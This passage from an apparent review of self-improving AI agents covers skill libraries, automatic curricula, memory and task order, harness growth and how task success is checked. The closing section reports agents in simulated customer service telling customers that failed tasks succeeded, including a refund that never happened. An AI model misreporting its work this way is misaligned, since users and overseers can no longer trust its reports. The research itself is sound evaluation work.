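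They also argue that the curated skills fit the benchmark too closely. In one task, the agent must find the days on which rivers flooded at certain measuring stations. The three skills for this task contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the web address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days. Li and colleagues had screened the skills for leaked answers, but a skill can pass that screen and still suit one task far better than anything a user is likely to find in a public collection.

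Agents can recover some of the loss by adapting the skills they find. In one version of the experiment, the agent read the retrieved skills, attempted the task, judged its attempt and wrote new skills before the scored attempt. When the collection included the curated skills, this adaptation raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general set of command-line tasks with no curated skills, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved ones and 65.5% with adapted ones.

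Here the budgets were unequal again, because the agent with adapted skills had an extra attempt at each task. But Claude had the same extra attempt on the SkillsBench tasks when only public skills were available, and its score went from 38.4% to 37.9%. This suggests that practice alone was not enough and that the retrieved skills had to contain something relevant. Adaptation can also lower scores, as when Kimi's score fell from 33.5% to 26.7% after it rewrote skills from the collection that included the curated ones.

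### Libraries that improved later work

The best evidence in favour of self-written libraries comes from robotics. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that write control programs for robot arms. The agent has one or two hours per task to write and test a program. A separate judge then runs the program from ten starting positions that the agent has not seen. Between tasks, the agent keeps a library of code skills and written memories taken from its best programs.

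The experiment deals directly with the suspicion that the agent is only trying more often. Wang and colleagues compared three conditions: an agent with its inherited library (*L*), an agent that started every task with an empty library (*V*), and the best of three fresh attempts without a library, each with a third of the time (*B*). The advantage of the library agent over repeated attempts then splits in two:

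*L* − *B* = (*V* − *B*) + (*L* − *V*).

*V* − *B* measures the gain from one long session over three short ones, and *L* − *V* measures the gain from the library. On RoboLab, the hardest family of simulated tasks, Kimi-k3 scored 51.9% with its library (*L*), 30.1% without it (*V*) and 6.4% with three short attempts (*B*). Of the 45.5-point gain over short attempts, 23.7 points came from the longer session and 21.8 from the library. Comparing only *L* with *B* would therefore make the library's effect look about twice as large as it was.

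The library's effect on RoboLab varied widely between models.

| Model | No library | Own library |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46.9% | 42.4% |
| Kimi-k3 | 30.1% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash (first 58 tasks) | 26.6% | 30.7% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 18.3% | 20.3% |

Reuse was easy to count because the programs import skills by name. Over the first half of the RoboLab tasks, Claude Opus 5's programs imported 202 different skills a total of 660 times. About half of its RoboLab programs used skills it had written in a different simulator. One such skill, for gripping a bowl by its rim, appeared in 66 later programs.

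In one task, Kimi-k3 had to put a Rubik's cube and a banana into a bowl. Without a skill library, its program brought the gripper down at the wrong angle and failed from all ten starting positions. With the library, its program called a skill from an earlier banana task that finds the banana's long axis and pinches across it, and it succeeded from all ten.

Reuse of written memories is harder to detect, but Wang and colleagues found some evidence of it. Between 83% and 93% of Claude Opus 5's programs contained names that appear in inherited memories but not in the programs it wrote without a library.

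Most entries in these libraries were still never used. The final programs imported only 16% to 21% of a library's skill modules, and the most-used tenth of skills accounted for 40% to 68% of all uses. Most entries in LEGO-Prover's library also went unused. In SEAR, though, the few active entries served many tasks. A low overall rate of use is therefore weak evidence against a library, although unused entries make it harder to search and maintain.

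Wang and colleagues also report that the gains came mostly on tasks that a model failed without a library. On LIBERO-PRO, a family of 160 simulated household tasks, the two weakest models gained 33 and 39 points on tasks where they had scored below 50% without a library, but only 2 and 4 points on tasks they could already solve. With three runs per task, however, some low scores are due to bad luck, and those would tend to rise on the next run even without a library.

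A second comparison, across four families of tasks, avoids this problem. Wang and colleagues grouped tasks by the results of two runs without a library, then compared a third run without a library to runs with one. On tasks where both of the first two runs failed completely, 32.5% of library runs had some success, compared with 22.5% of third runs. On the remaining tasks, 33.7% of library runs beat the average of the first two runs, compared with 26.1% of third runs. The library helped by a similar amount in both groups, so the results support the claim that it helped, but not that it helped mainly on tasks the model failed without it.

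#### Repetitive work with software tools

*SkillCraft* (Chen, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks closer to ordinary computer work. The 126 tasks use tools such as a weather service and a code-hosting site, and each repeats a similar job for three to five items, for example analysing five code repositories. An agent can save a sequence of tool calls as a program and reuse it on the next item or in a later task. A program enters the library only after it has run without errors and passed a check for empty results, so these skills are more like Voyager's than those in SkillsBench.

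GPT-5.2 solved 114 tasks with saved skills and 109 without them. The larger benefit was efficiency, as it was for Voyager's library on unseen tasks. On the tasks that GPT-5.2 solved both with and without saved skills, it used 79% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) when it had the skills.

Chen and colleagues also counted how often the agent ran each saved skill and how many of those runs worked. Models whose skills ran more reliably tended to solve more tasks, with a correlation of 0.65, but a model that is good at programming would do well on both measures. Because the researchers built the tasks to repeat, the savings show what a library can do with repetitive work, but not how much real work is that repetitive.

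#### Spreadsheets

SkillAxe appears to be the most dramatic success. Gautam and colleagues at Microsoft tested it with Excel Copilot, the company's spreadsheet agent. They used 200 tasks to build a skill library and 50 others to test it. The agent passed 16% of the test tasks without a library and 52% with SkillAxe's 22 skills, which a model had written and then refined using records of the agent's work.

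The agent also passed 52% with an unrefined library of 69 skills, and it passed and failed the same tasks with both libraries. Refinement therefore made the library smaller without making the agent more accurate. The cause of the 36-point gain is also unclear. Gautam and colleagues report an "activation" rate of 35.8% for the refined library and 20.0% for the unrefined one. If activation means the share of test runs in which the agent opened a skill, the contents of the unrefined library could have turned failure into success in at most 20% of runs, which is too few to explain the whole gain. The list of skill names and descriptions, which the agent saw in every run, may have helped by itself, or the conditions may have differed otherwise.

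Skills written in advance don't draw on what an agent learns from attempting the tasks. SkillAxe, which was tested on SkillsBench, partly fills this gap. The agent did each task with and without a self-written skill, and a model compared the two results and then rewrote the skill. The pass rate was 26.7% without skills, 32.5% with the original self-written skills, 41.6% after rewriting and 51.9% with skills from human experts.

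All of the gain over no skills came from agents finishing more often. They produced gradable results on 72.7% of tasks with skills and 46.7% without, and 57.1% of those results passed in both cases. The rewriting used the same tasks as the test, which weakens this evidence. On a score that gives partial credit, rewriting raised the result only from 25.8% to 27.3%, well within the margin of error.

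### Conditions that separate gains from losses

A skill library is useful only if later tasks share parts with earlier ones and the model doesn't already handle those parts reliably. In SEAR, Wang and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model and task family. The library added an average of 12.0 points where the model scored between 30% and 80% without it. Above 80% it added 0.9 points, since there was little left to gain. Below 30% it added 3.0 points, because weak models saved few skills worth reusing and seldom called the ones they had saved.

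SkillsBench shows a similar pattern across fields. Curated skills added 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, where models have probably seen more of the relevant procedures in training. An office agent that already files expense reports without mistakes would gain little accuracy from a library, though SkillCraft suggests that it might file them much more cheaply.

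The contents of a skill library matter as much as having one. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol libraries written by other models. On RoboLab, it scored 46.9% with no library, 42.4% with its own, 55.7% with Kimi-k3's and 60.6% with Claude Opus 5's. The model was the same each time, so the difference came from the libraries. Kimi-k3's library consisted largely of general routines for gripping and aligning. GPT-5.6-sol's held mostly recipes for locating objects, and in the failures that Wang and colleagues inspected, the model had reused thresholds and offsets from earlier scenes and kept adjusting them after they stopped working.

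GPT-5.6-sol had taken those skills from its own best programs, so practice doesn't guarantee a useful library. A procedure can work on the task that produced it and still be too specific for the next one, as LEGO-Prover's lemmas were, even though Isabelle had checked them. Voyager's programs could have the same problem, because its critic approves a program after one success in one place. But Minecraft's recipes are the same everywhere, so a program that makes one pickaxe will usually make another, whereas a procedure for one supplier's invoices may not work on another's.

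The agent also has to pick the right skill and recognise when it doesn't apply. In SkillsBench, tasks with up to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. Skills of short or medium length added about 20 points. The longest added 0.7, but only five tasks had skills that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, curated skills lowered the pass rate. When Li and colleagues read some of those runs, they found agents following a correct but cumbersome procedure where a simpler one would have worked, or abandoning a better approach of their own. The skills described one correct way to do the task and included no guidance on when to use another.

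## Automatic curricula and the order of tasks

The skills in an agent's library depend on which tasks it attempts and in what order. In Voyager, the automatic curriculum controls both, and replacing it with randomly drawn items cut the agent's discoveries by 93%. Whether deployed agents need a similar curriculum depends on what it does that other ways of ordering tasks don't.

A curriculum is automatic if the agent's own results help determine what it practises next. If *R* is the record of tasks the agent has passed and failed, and *s* is its current situation, an automatic curriculum is a rule *C* that returns the next practice task, *t* = *C*(*R*, *s*). A fixed easy-to-hard list, such as Voyager's hand-written curriculum, does not depend on *R*, so its fifth task is the same whether the agent passed the first four or failed them all.

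Planning is different again, because someone has already set the task and the plan only divides it up. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work from images, separates the changes an agent makes to its workflow during one task from the changes it keeps for later tasks. A plan is no longer needed once the task is finished, whereas a practice task is only worth doing for what the agent keeps afterwards. In Voyager, GPT-4 proposed practice tasks during exploration and subgoals when the task was already set.

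Deployed agents usually have neither a task list nor a curriculum. They take requests as users send them, so the order depends on what users need.

### Why order matters

Some Minecraft tasks are impossible until the agent has made the right tool, however good its programs are. Office work is occasionally like this, for example when a report needs figures from an account that the agent hasn't opened yet. More often, an earlier task only teaches the agent something useful for a later one. An agent that has never exported a sales report can still work out how when a presentation requires one, though it may take longer or make a mistake.

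How often the agent succeeds also affects how much it learns. Suppose it tries a task eight times and learns by comparing the successes with the failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one of each is

1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸,

which is 99% when *p* is one half but only 34% when *p* is 5% or 95%. A curriculum that keeps tasks near the middle therefore wastes fewer attempts. Memory systems face a version of the same problem. Agent Workflow Memory stores nothing from a task that the agent fails, and a task that the agent finds trivial is unlikely to yield a workflow it needed.

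Early entries also have more chances to influence the agent than late ones. If the agent stores a mistaken lesson on the tenth of 800 tasks, it can retrieve that lesson on any of the remaining 790 and may draw further mistaken lessons from those tasks.

### Shuffling the tasks of web agents

Most published results can't reveal these effects because researchers usually run a benchmark's tasks once, in numerical order. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce (2026) repeated the runs and shuffled the tasks. They tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, the system that stores general lessons from both successes and failures.

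The tasks came from three benchmarks. WebArena has 812 tasks on websites that include a shop, a forum, a map and the code-hosting service GitLab. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks that require the agent to understand images, and SCUBA has 267 usable tasks in customer-management software. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini acted as the agent and wrote the memories. Every experiment had three runs. The original systems rely on a model to judge whether a task succeeded, but here the memory writer received the benchmark's official result after each task, so a model's mistaken judgements can't explain the results.

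The table gives average pass rates. Where it shows two figures, they are for two different shuffled orders.

| Condition | WebArena | VisualWebArena | SCUBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8% | 54.9% | 29.7% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, default order | 54.1% | 54.5% | 28.0% |
| Agent Workflow Memory, shuffled | 49.1%, 49.8% | 52.4%, 52.9% | not tested |
| ReasoningBank, default order | 56.3% | 55.6% | 31.1% |
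| ReasoningBank, shuffled | 49.8%, 50.7% | 56.0%, 56.4% | not tested |

On WebArena, adding ReasoningBank raised the agent's pass rate by 1.5 points in the default task order and lowered it by about 4.5 when the tasks were shuffled. The gain may be noise. If memory had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear 23% of the time, and three further runs lowered that figure only to 7%. The loss is harder to dismiss. Useless memories should have left the agent near 54.8%, its pass rate without memory, so memories collected in a shuffled order seem to have made it worse. The difference between orders was largest on GitLab, where the agent passed 53.9% of tasks without memory, 59.3% with ReasoningBank in the default order, and about 46% in either shuffled order.

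The effect isn't universal, since ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena after shuffling. Agent Workflow Memory got worse on both benchmarks.

WebArena's default order runs roughly from easy to hard. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the pass rate of the agent without a memory starts at around 75% and falls below 40% after task 150. They suspect that the task writers began with easy tasks. In earlier tests, these memory systems therefore had the benefit of an unintended easy-to-hard order. The experiment shows that order can matter, but not that it has to adapt to the agent, because the default order was fixed. Shuffling may also have separated similar tasks, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

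#### Differences between identical runs

Memory also made the results less repeatable. Ye and colleagues divided the three benchmarks into 12 groups of tasks and measured the standard deviation between runs for each memory system. Adding memory raised it in 17 of the 24 cases, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. On GitLab, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without a memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank. A lucky success early in a run can change what the agent stores and therefore how it approaches later tasks.

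Standard deviations from three runs are rough, though, and the pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 cases with the open model GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, about what chance would produce. All three models still showed large differences between runs. This matters to a company because its agent gets only one run, so two copies of the same agent in similar offices could end up with noticeably different abilities.

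A more flexible form of memory did no better. In another test, an agent wrote notes and skills to files as it worked with office tools such as calendars and email. Overall success fell from 24.5% to 22.3% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 30.5% to 29.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

#### Lessons about actions the agent can't take

Ye and colleagues read some of ReasoningBank's memories to find out what had gone wrong. The prompt for writing memories didn't mention that the agent could only use a browser, and the model often recommended using a website's API, which lets programs exchange data directly. This agent couldn't use one. In other memories, the model recommended asking the user for confirmation, which the benchmark doesn't allow either. An agent that followed this advice could wait until its time ran out.

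Ambiguous tasks caused similar trouble. In one task, the user mentioned teeth grinding and asked to see something that could help. The intended answer was a mouth guard from the online shop. The agent gave medical advice instead, failed the task, and saved a memory about gathering details from the patient before offering guidance.

The clearest case of an early entry spreading to later tasks comes from the map site, where directions sometimes failed to load. One task was to check whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to Duquesne University within an hour. The agent took the coordinates from the page's URL, calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied it by 1.3 and estimated the driving time. It correctly answered yes and saved the method as a "robust routing fallback". The earlier this method entered a run's memory, the more often the agent retrieved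 it on later tasks, including ones where it should have used the site's own directions.

Ye and colleagues then gave the memory writer each task's scoring rules, a record of failed clicks, and an instruction to avoid APIs, outside websites and requests for confirmation. Together, these additions raised ReasoningBank's pass rate from 49.8% to 52.7% in one shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the other. Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss, apparently measured from the default-order score of 56.3%. The agent still did worse than it had without a memory, and a deployed agent would rarely have scoring rules to learn from.

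These examples explain how a memory can do harm, but not fully why shuffling the tasks makes the harm worse. One plausible reason is that the agent meets hard tasks sooner, so it writes more speculative lessons while it still has most of its tasks left to do.

### Agents that set their own practice tasks

A company can let its agent practise before customers send any requests, since it can't ask them to send the easy ones first. Three recent systems, SEAgent, ACuRL and RSIAgent, practise on desktop software using tasks they generate themselves. SEAgent and ACuRL train the model's weights, so they are better evidence about choosing tasks than about keeping a skill library. RSIAgent stores what it learns in files and leaves the weights unchanged.

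#### SEAgent

*SEAgent* (Sun, Liu et al., 2025) started with a small model that could operate a computer but passed only 11.3% of test tasks in five programs, including the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. One model describes the program's opening screen in words. Another uses the description to write some basic tasks and a short guidebook to the software. After the agent tries the tasks, the guidebook grows to include what the agent came across. For example, adding a rectangle to a slide opens a panel with settings for colour and transparency, so the next round of tasks might include drawing a green rectangle with 50% transparency.

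After three rounds, the agent passed 32.2% of the test tasks with a separately trained model for each program. A single model trained on the combined experience of all five reached 34.5%.

Success also depended on the judge, a model that Sun and colleagues had trained to read the whole series of screenshots from an attempt. One version of the agent started at 13.0% in VS Code and rose to 34.8% with this judge, but fell to 11.6% with a general-purpose judge ten times the size. It is harder to tell how much the curriculum contributed, because two older training methods reached only 21.8% with tasks from the same generator, and no version used a fixed set of tasks.

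#### ACuRL

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, ran that comparison. Their system, ACuRL, first lets the agent explore a program freely and look through documents collected from the web, such as slide decks and emails. GPT-5 uses the records of this exploration to write 256 practice tasks per round. The agent tries each task eight times, and its success rate determines what comes next:

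- Above 70%, GPT-5 writes a harder version, with more steps or an extra skill.
- Between 30% and 70%, it writes tasks that need the same skills in a different situation.
- Below 30%, it breaks the task into simpler ones that each practise part of it.

People checked 144 of the generated tasks and found eight that were unclear or impossible. An automatic judge compares the state of the program before and after each attempt and looks for evidence that the agent met every requirement. It agreed with human judges on 93.7% of 288 sampled attempts.

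Across six programs, the agents gained between 3 and 29 percentage points in the program they had practised in. The largest gain, from 51.1% to 80.0%, was in an email program with only 15 test tasks. Xue and colleagues also varied how they chose the practice tasks in the presentation program Impress, where the agent passed 31.1% of test tasks before any practice.

| Practice tasks | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
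|---|---|---|---|
| New each round, adapted to the agent's results | 34.2% | 38.8% | 40.7% |
| New each round, ignoring the agent's results | 29.8% | 33.6% | 36.4% |
| The same tasks throughout | 34.2% | 34.0% | 32.6% |

This is the closest match outside games to Voyager's random-curriculum test, but the effect of adapting tasks to the agent is much smaller. The agent still gained 5.3 points when its tasks weren't adapted to its results, more than half of the 9.6 points it gained when they were. The comparison is also fairer than Voyager's, because a randomly chosen editing task is usually possible, though it may be too easy or too hard. Getting new tasks mattered more here than matching them to the agent, although the result comes from one program and one model.

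#### RSIAgent

*RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among a curriculum agent that designs practice projects, an actor that writes programs to carry them out, and a verifier that inspects the result without seeing the actor's reasoning or memory. Practice begins with about eight varied projects. The curriculum agent then sets harder projects one at a time, choosing each based on what went wrong or remains uncertain.

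To prepare for a test task that involves booking train seats, the actor practiced on a web page where seats became free at intervals. It had to pick the first moment when two suitable seats were free in the same row. It misread some seats because the table's columns changed width, so its memory now includes a note to locate the columns again after every change.

On 82 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks, practice raised the number fully completed from 31 (37.8%) to 35 (42.7%). The average score with partial credit rose from 72.0% to 79.0%. On 67 professional tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the number completed rose from 33 to 34.

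These gains are weak evidence about how well practice prepares an agent for unknown requests, because the curriculum agent reads the test task before it designs the practice, and in the later stage the actor attempts the test task itself. Zhu and colleagues had new scores for only 41 of the 82 OSWorld tasks and 19 of the 67 other tasks, and kept the old scores for the rest. In at least one batch, they picked tasks that the agent had not fully solved. The agent would probably have done better on some of those on a second try, even without practice.

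### Whether the model knows enough to propose tasks

GPT-4 could propose a sensible route through Minecraft partly because its training data included so much text about the game. A model may know much less about a specialist program or a system that only one company uses.

Sun and colleagues tested this by comparing VS Code with Celestia, an astronomy program that few models have seen much of. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote the practice tasks, two earlier methods of generating them led to pass rates of 27.5% and 34.6% in VS Code, but zero in Celestia. With SEAgent's guidebook, the agent reached 37.7% in VS Code and 9.1% in Celestia. Using a stronger task writer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved every result. In Celestia, the earlier methods rose to 3% and 5%, and the guidebook method to 12%. Celestia had only 33 test tasks, so these differences amount to a few tasks each, but they fit the idea that prior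 knowledge matters and that exploring the software can make up for some of what the model doesn't know.

A test by Xue and colleagues suggests the same. They replaced GPT-5 as the task writer with Qwen3-VL-8B, a far smaller model that also had the records of the agent's exploration. After one round of practice in Impress, the pass rate rose from 27.0% to 29.5% with the small model's tasks and to 30.8% with GPT-5's. But Impress is ordinary office software, so even a small model probably knew what people do with it.

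I would expect exploration to work less well for a company's rules than for its software.

An agent can click an "approve" button to learn what it does, but it needs another way to learn that invoices above a certain amount require a second signature if that rule exists only in a policy document or an accountant's head. Someone would have to give the curriculum that information before it could propose realistic practice tasks.

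### Whether the agent can practise safely

Mistakes in Minecraft do almost no harm, but an agent practising on a live company system could email a customer or delete a file. Xue and colleagues warn about accidental deletion in particular.

The natural reply is that companies can provide sandboxes, closed environments where mistakes have no outside effects, including copies of their own systems. This is convincing for software that runs on a single machine. Xue and colleagues ran 128 virtual machines on one server with 96 processor cores. Writing the tasks and judging the attempts cost about $140 per program, not counting the eight high-end graphics processors that trained the model. An agent that only writes to a memory wouldn't need the training hardware. RSIAgent's harness also saves the state of the machine before the verifier runs its tests and restores it afterwards.

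Copying a whole business process is harder. A copy of the customer database with invented customers would let the agent practise entering orders, but not dealing with a supplier who replies late or misunderstands a question. Copies also go out of date, so a practice ground would need upkeep for as long as the agent is in use. Ye and colleagues had to drop some of SCUBA's tasks because the website had changed after the tasks were written. Xue and colleagues found that a new software version, operating system or screen resolution could cut an agent's success rate by up to 51%, and that further practice in the changed software raised it again.

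### Whether practice resembles demand

Voyager practised almost exactly what its score measured, but an office agent has to prepare for requests that other people will write.

ACuRL provides some evidence that this can work. Practice on model-generated tasks helped its agent with test tasks from existing benchmarks, but both kinds of task are short and self-contained. Sun and colleagues note that a human expert would need fewer than 20 steps for the tasks in their own tests, and they leave workflows that take hours to future research.

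Practice can also miss an important weakness, even when the curriculum agent knows what the test will be. Zhu and colleagues looked at failed attempts to fill in forms with some facts missing. The curriculum agent had set practice on processing documents, resolving conflicting information and making sure submissions were saved, but it never set a project in which the actor had to get a missing fact from the user. The actor's memory therefore kept faulty rules, such as treating a marker for missing data as a valid answer, and the actor continued to use them.

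Unlike these researchers, a company has a record of what its users have asked for. A curriculum could draw on that record to give the agent practice on common requests, or on those it handled badly. This would help most where future requests resemble past ones.

### Whether stronger models need less ordering

A model that can already do most tasks has less need to learn the prerequisites first. Some results support this reply. ReasoningBank reported a gain of 7.2 points on WebArena tasks for an agent that passed 46.7% without a memory, whereas Ye and colleagues found a gain of only 1.5 points with their stronger starting agent. RSIAgent likewise had little room to improve on Agents' Last Exam, where it scored 83.8% with partial credit before any practice.

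An agent that needs less help from a good task order may still be harmed by a bad one. Ye and colleagues ran ReasoningBank with three models on WebArena, using the default order and one of the shuffled orders.

| Model | No memory | Default order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 40.6% | 40.5% | 37.0% |

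The model that did best without a memory lost the most performance when the tasks were shuffled. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and all three date from 2025, so today's strongest models may be less affected. But there is no good evidence yet that using a more capable model protects an agent from the effects of learning lessons in an unhelpful order.

A company that can't control the order of its users' requests can still control which of them the agent learns from. For example, it could hold back a lesson from a difficult task until the agent has tested the lesson on another task. Ye and colleagues call for research on filtering out faulty memories before they affect later work, since without such a check a stored lesson is only a guess about why an attempt succeeded or failed.

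## Dependence on clean interfaces and reliable checks of success

An agent can test a lesson before relying on it only if its actions have predictable effects and it can find out what they achieved. Voyager mostly met both conditions. It acted by calling functions with fixed meanings, and its critic could judge most tasks by checking a list of items. When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73% fewer items. Much office work has neither a set of functions with fixed meanings nor a list that shows whether a task succeeded.

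### What Mineflayer gave Voyager

Wang and colleagues gave Voyager a clean interface and left movement to Mineflayer because they wanted to study how an agent accumulates abilities, not how it sees or moves. For the same reason, they did not compare Voyager with Minecraft agents that work from screen images and low-level controls. The table compares the main features of Voyager's interface with those of three workplace settings.

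| | Minecraft through Mineflayer | Browser | Desktop | A company's internal systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Named functions, such as `craftItem` | Clicks and typing on page elements that may move or reload | Clicks at screen positions, keystrokes and some commands | A mix of web pages, older programs and direct connections, each with its own permissions |
| Information | Exact inventory and position, as text | A text outline or screenshot of the current page | A screenshot, with most files and settings out of view | Records in several systems, some of which the agent can't open |
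| Errors | A message that names the missing material | Sometimes a message, sometimes no visible change | An edit may look finished but remain unsaved | A form may accept the wrong account code |
| Rules | The same in every run | Owners redesign their sites | Updates move menus and change defaults | Policies and approval limits change |

Predictable actions matter most for stored code. A Minecraft program that calls `craftItem` will do the same thing next month, but a stored web program often identifies buttons and boxes by temporary ID numbers. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains that a page may update after the program's first click, so that the remaining numbers point to other elements or to nothing. The program may then stop with an error, do nothing, or click the wrong button. An agent that looks at the page before every action avoids this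 problem but loses the stored program's speed advantage.

Other changes happen over months. *SKILL.nb* (2026) compares three versions of GitLab. In version 15.7, a user opened a project's history by clicking on the number of commits, or saved changes. Version 16.11 had a History button instead, and version 18.9 moved it. A procedure recorded in version 15.7 no longer matched the page, even for the same task on the same project. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem in automated website tests, which break mostly because elements move, not because the site drops a feature. An agent that treats a stored procedure as advice therefore has a fair chance of recovering, since what it needs is usually still on the site.

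Sites can also differ from one visit to the next. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists experimental page designs, translations, pop-ups, slow connections and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) among the things that disrupt web agents.

Careful design can make skills sturdier. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) describes web skills that identify an element by its role, such as "the search input", instead of by an ID. When its developers scrambled the hidden attributes of WebArena's pages, added delays, or repeated the tasks a week later, the success rate fell by at most 2.1 points, compared with about 4 points for two other skill-based agents. But these tests were mild, because WebArena's sites run from fixed copies that hardly change in a week, and scrambling attributes doesn't move any buttons. Xue and colleagues found that new software versions or screen settings could cut an agent's success rate by up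 to 51%, which is a better guide to what a major update might do.

#### Error messages

Voyager's designers wrote the notes about missing materials themselves, and a company could add similar messages to its own systems.

A robotics example shows how much detailed records of function calls can help. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that could see a radio on a table but repeatedly failed to reach it. The system records the inputs and results of every call to a perception, planning or movement function. This record showed that the planner kept rejecting positions too close to the table, which a report of failure alone would not have revealed. The agent wrote a routine that tried other angles, and the robot picked up the radio.

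Wang and colleagues did not test Voyager with a worse interface, so the interface's overall contribution was not measured. They removed the progress notes and the error messages in separate ablations. Each removal reduced the number of discoveries, but by less than removing the critic did. The agent still had named functions and an exact inventory in these tests, so the results probably understate how much it depended on its interface.

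### Adding tools, skills and helpers to a working agent

An interface can become harder to use as it grows, even if its existing parts never change. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, September 2026) tested this by adding to the harness while keeping the tasks the same. The tasks come from Agents' Last Exam and EnterpriseOps-Gym, a collection of simulated business systems for work such as email, human resources and customer service.

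The benchmark has 802 tasks, arranged in 17 sequences of three to six stages. Each sequence adds one kind of capability: tools, skills, or specialist helper agents that a lead agent delegates work to. The most widely needed capabilities are added first. A task enters at the first stage that has everything it requires, and it stays unchanged in later stages. By the last stage, on average, 89% of the available tools are irrelevant to a given task.

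In the main test, a fresh agent with no memory starts at every stage and attempts the old tasks as well as the new ones. If *a*ᵢ is the pass rate on the *i*th group of tasks when it first appears, *b*ᵢ the pass rate on the same group at the final stage, and *n*ᵢ the number of tasks in it, the retention measure is

Σ *n*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ) / Σ *n*ᵢ,

summed over every group except the last. A negative value means that the agent got worse at tasks it could do before. Ke and colleagues report it as a relative change, so a fall from 10% to 9% counts as −10%.

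The table shows the largest loss for each kind of capability. It also shows the overall pass rate of GPT-5 agents with only the capabilities each task needed, followed by their rate with everything released so far.

| Addition | Pass rate, business systems | Pass rate, Agents' Last Exam | Largest loss on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0% → 30.2% | 11.6% → 12.2% | −5.3% |
| Skills | 18.9% → 18.9% | 7.4% → 8.3% | −4.0% |
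| Helper agents | 6.5% → 8.8% | 5.3% → 4.2% | −34.7% |

The 34.7% loss amounts to one or two more failed tasks, because it occurred on Agents' Last Exam, where the lead agent passed only about 5% of tasks to begin with. (An overview figure in the paper gives larger losses of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, presumably from a different calculation.) The losses for tools and skills were small. Extra tools raised the overall pass rate, though on the business systems the agent used almost three times as many tokens.

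The delegation records are more informative than the headline figure. Ke and colleagues found that, on the business tasks, the lead agent failed more often by no longer calling helpers that had contributed to its earlier successes, though they were still available and still worked, than by sending work to irrelevant newcomers.

Adding skills may have done little harm because an agent has to fetch a skill before its contents can distract it. Voyager had a similar safeguard, since it retrieved only five stored programs at a time, however many it had. But the GPT-5 agents opened almost none of the available skills, so the library had little chance to confuse them.

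Ke and colleagues also tested agents that learned from practice tasks as the harness grew. With the full set of tools, ReasoningBank raised the pass rate on the business systems from 30.2% to 36.9%, but on Agents' Last Exam it scored 11.1%, compared with 12.2% without learning. Memories can therefore still be useful as the interface grows, but they aren't always.

A deployed agent will face harder conditions than these. In *EvoHarnessBench*, capabilities only accumulate, according to Salesforce Research's summary of the project. Companies also replace and withdraw tools, which can leave a stored procedure with a step that no longer works.

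### Who decides that a task succeeded

A verifier can be a deterministic test, a model acting as judge, a human, or the agent's own report. A deterministic test is code that compares a file, a database or a program's output with what it should be, and it gives the same result every time. A model acting as judge reads the record of an attempt, often with screenshots, and assesses whether it succeeded. A human can do the same, but more slowly. Accepting the agent's own report that it has finished takes the least work.

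Any of these checks can be wrong in two ways. It can accept a failed or flawed attempt (a false acceptance) or reject a successful one (a false rejection). False acceptances are usually worse for a skill library because they store a bad procedure for later use, whereas a false rejection loses a good procedure that the agent may find again.

Voyager's critic was a model acting as judge, but its evidence was almost as clear as a deterministic test's. After a task to craft an iron pickaxe, the inventory either holds one or doesn't. The name of the task also states the whole requirement, so any iron pickaxe counts as success.

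The critic still made mistakes. Wang and colleagues mention that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string, which spiders drop when they die, as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. This is a false rejection on a task with slightly indirect evidence of success. Wang and colleagues give no false acceptance rate.

The critic could not judge buildings, because Voyager received no images and a list of blocks doesn't show whether a house looks right. So even within Minecraft, the agent needed human help to build a house and a Nether portal (a doorway to another part of the game), since its inventory didn't show whether it had succeeded. People either took over the critic's job, by looking at the structure and describing what was wrong, or the curriculum's, by dividing the building into steps.

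### Measured error rates

#### The agent's own report

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. In 1,730 of them, the final state of the database showed that the agent had failed. The agent still reported success in 45% of the failed airline tasks and 47% of the failed retail tasks. In one example, an agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no such change.

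In telecom tasks, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer in these tasks can check for itself whether, for instance, a phone is working again. That may be why agents made so few false claims, but the telecom tasks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

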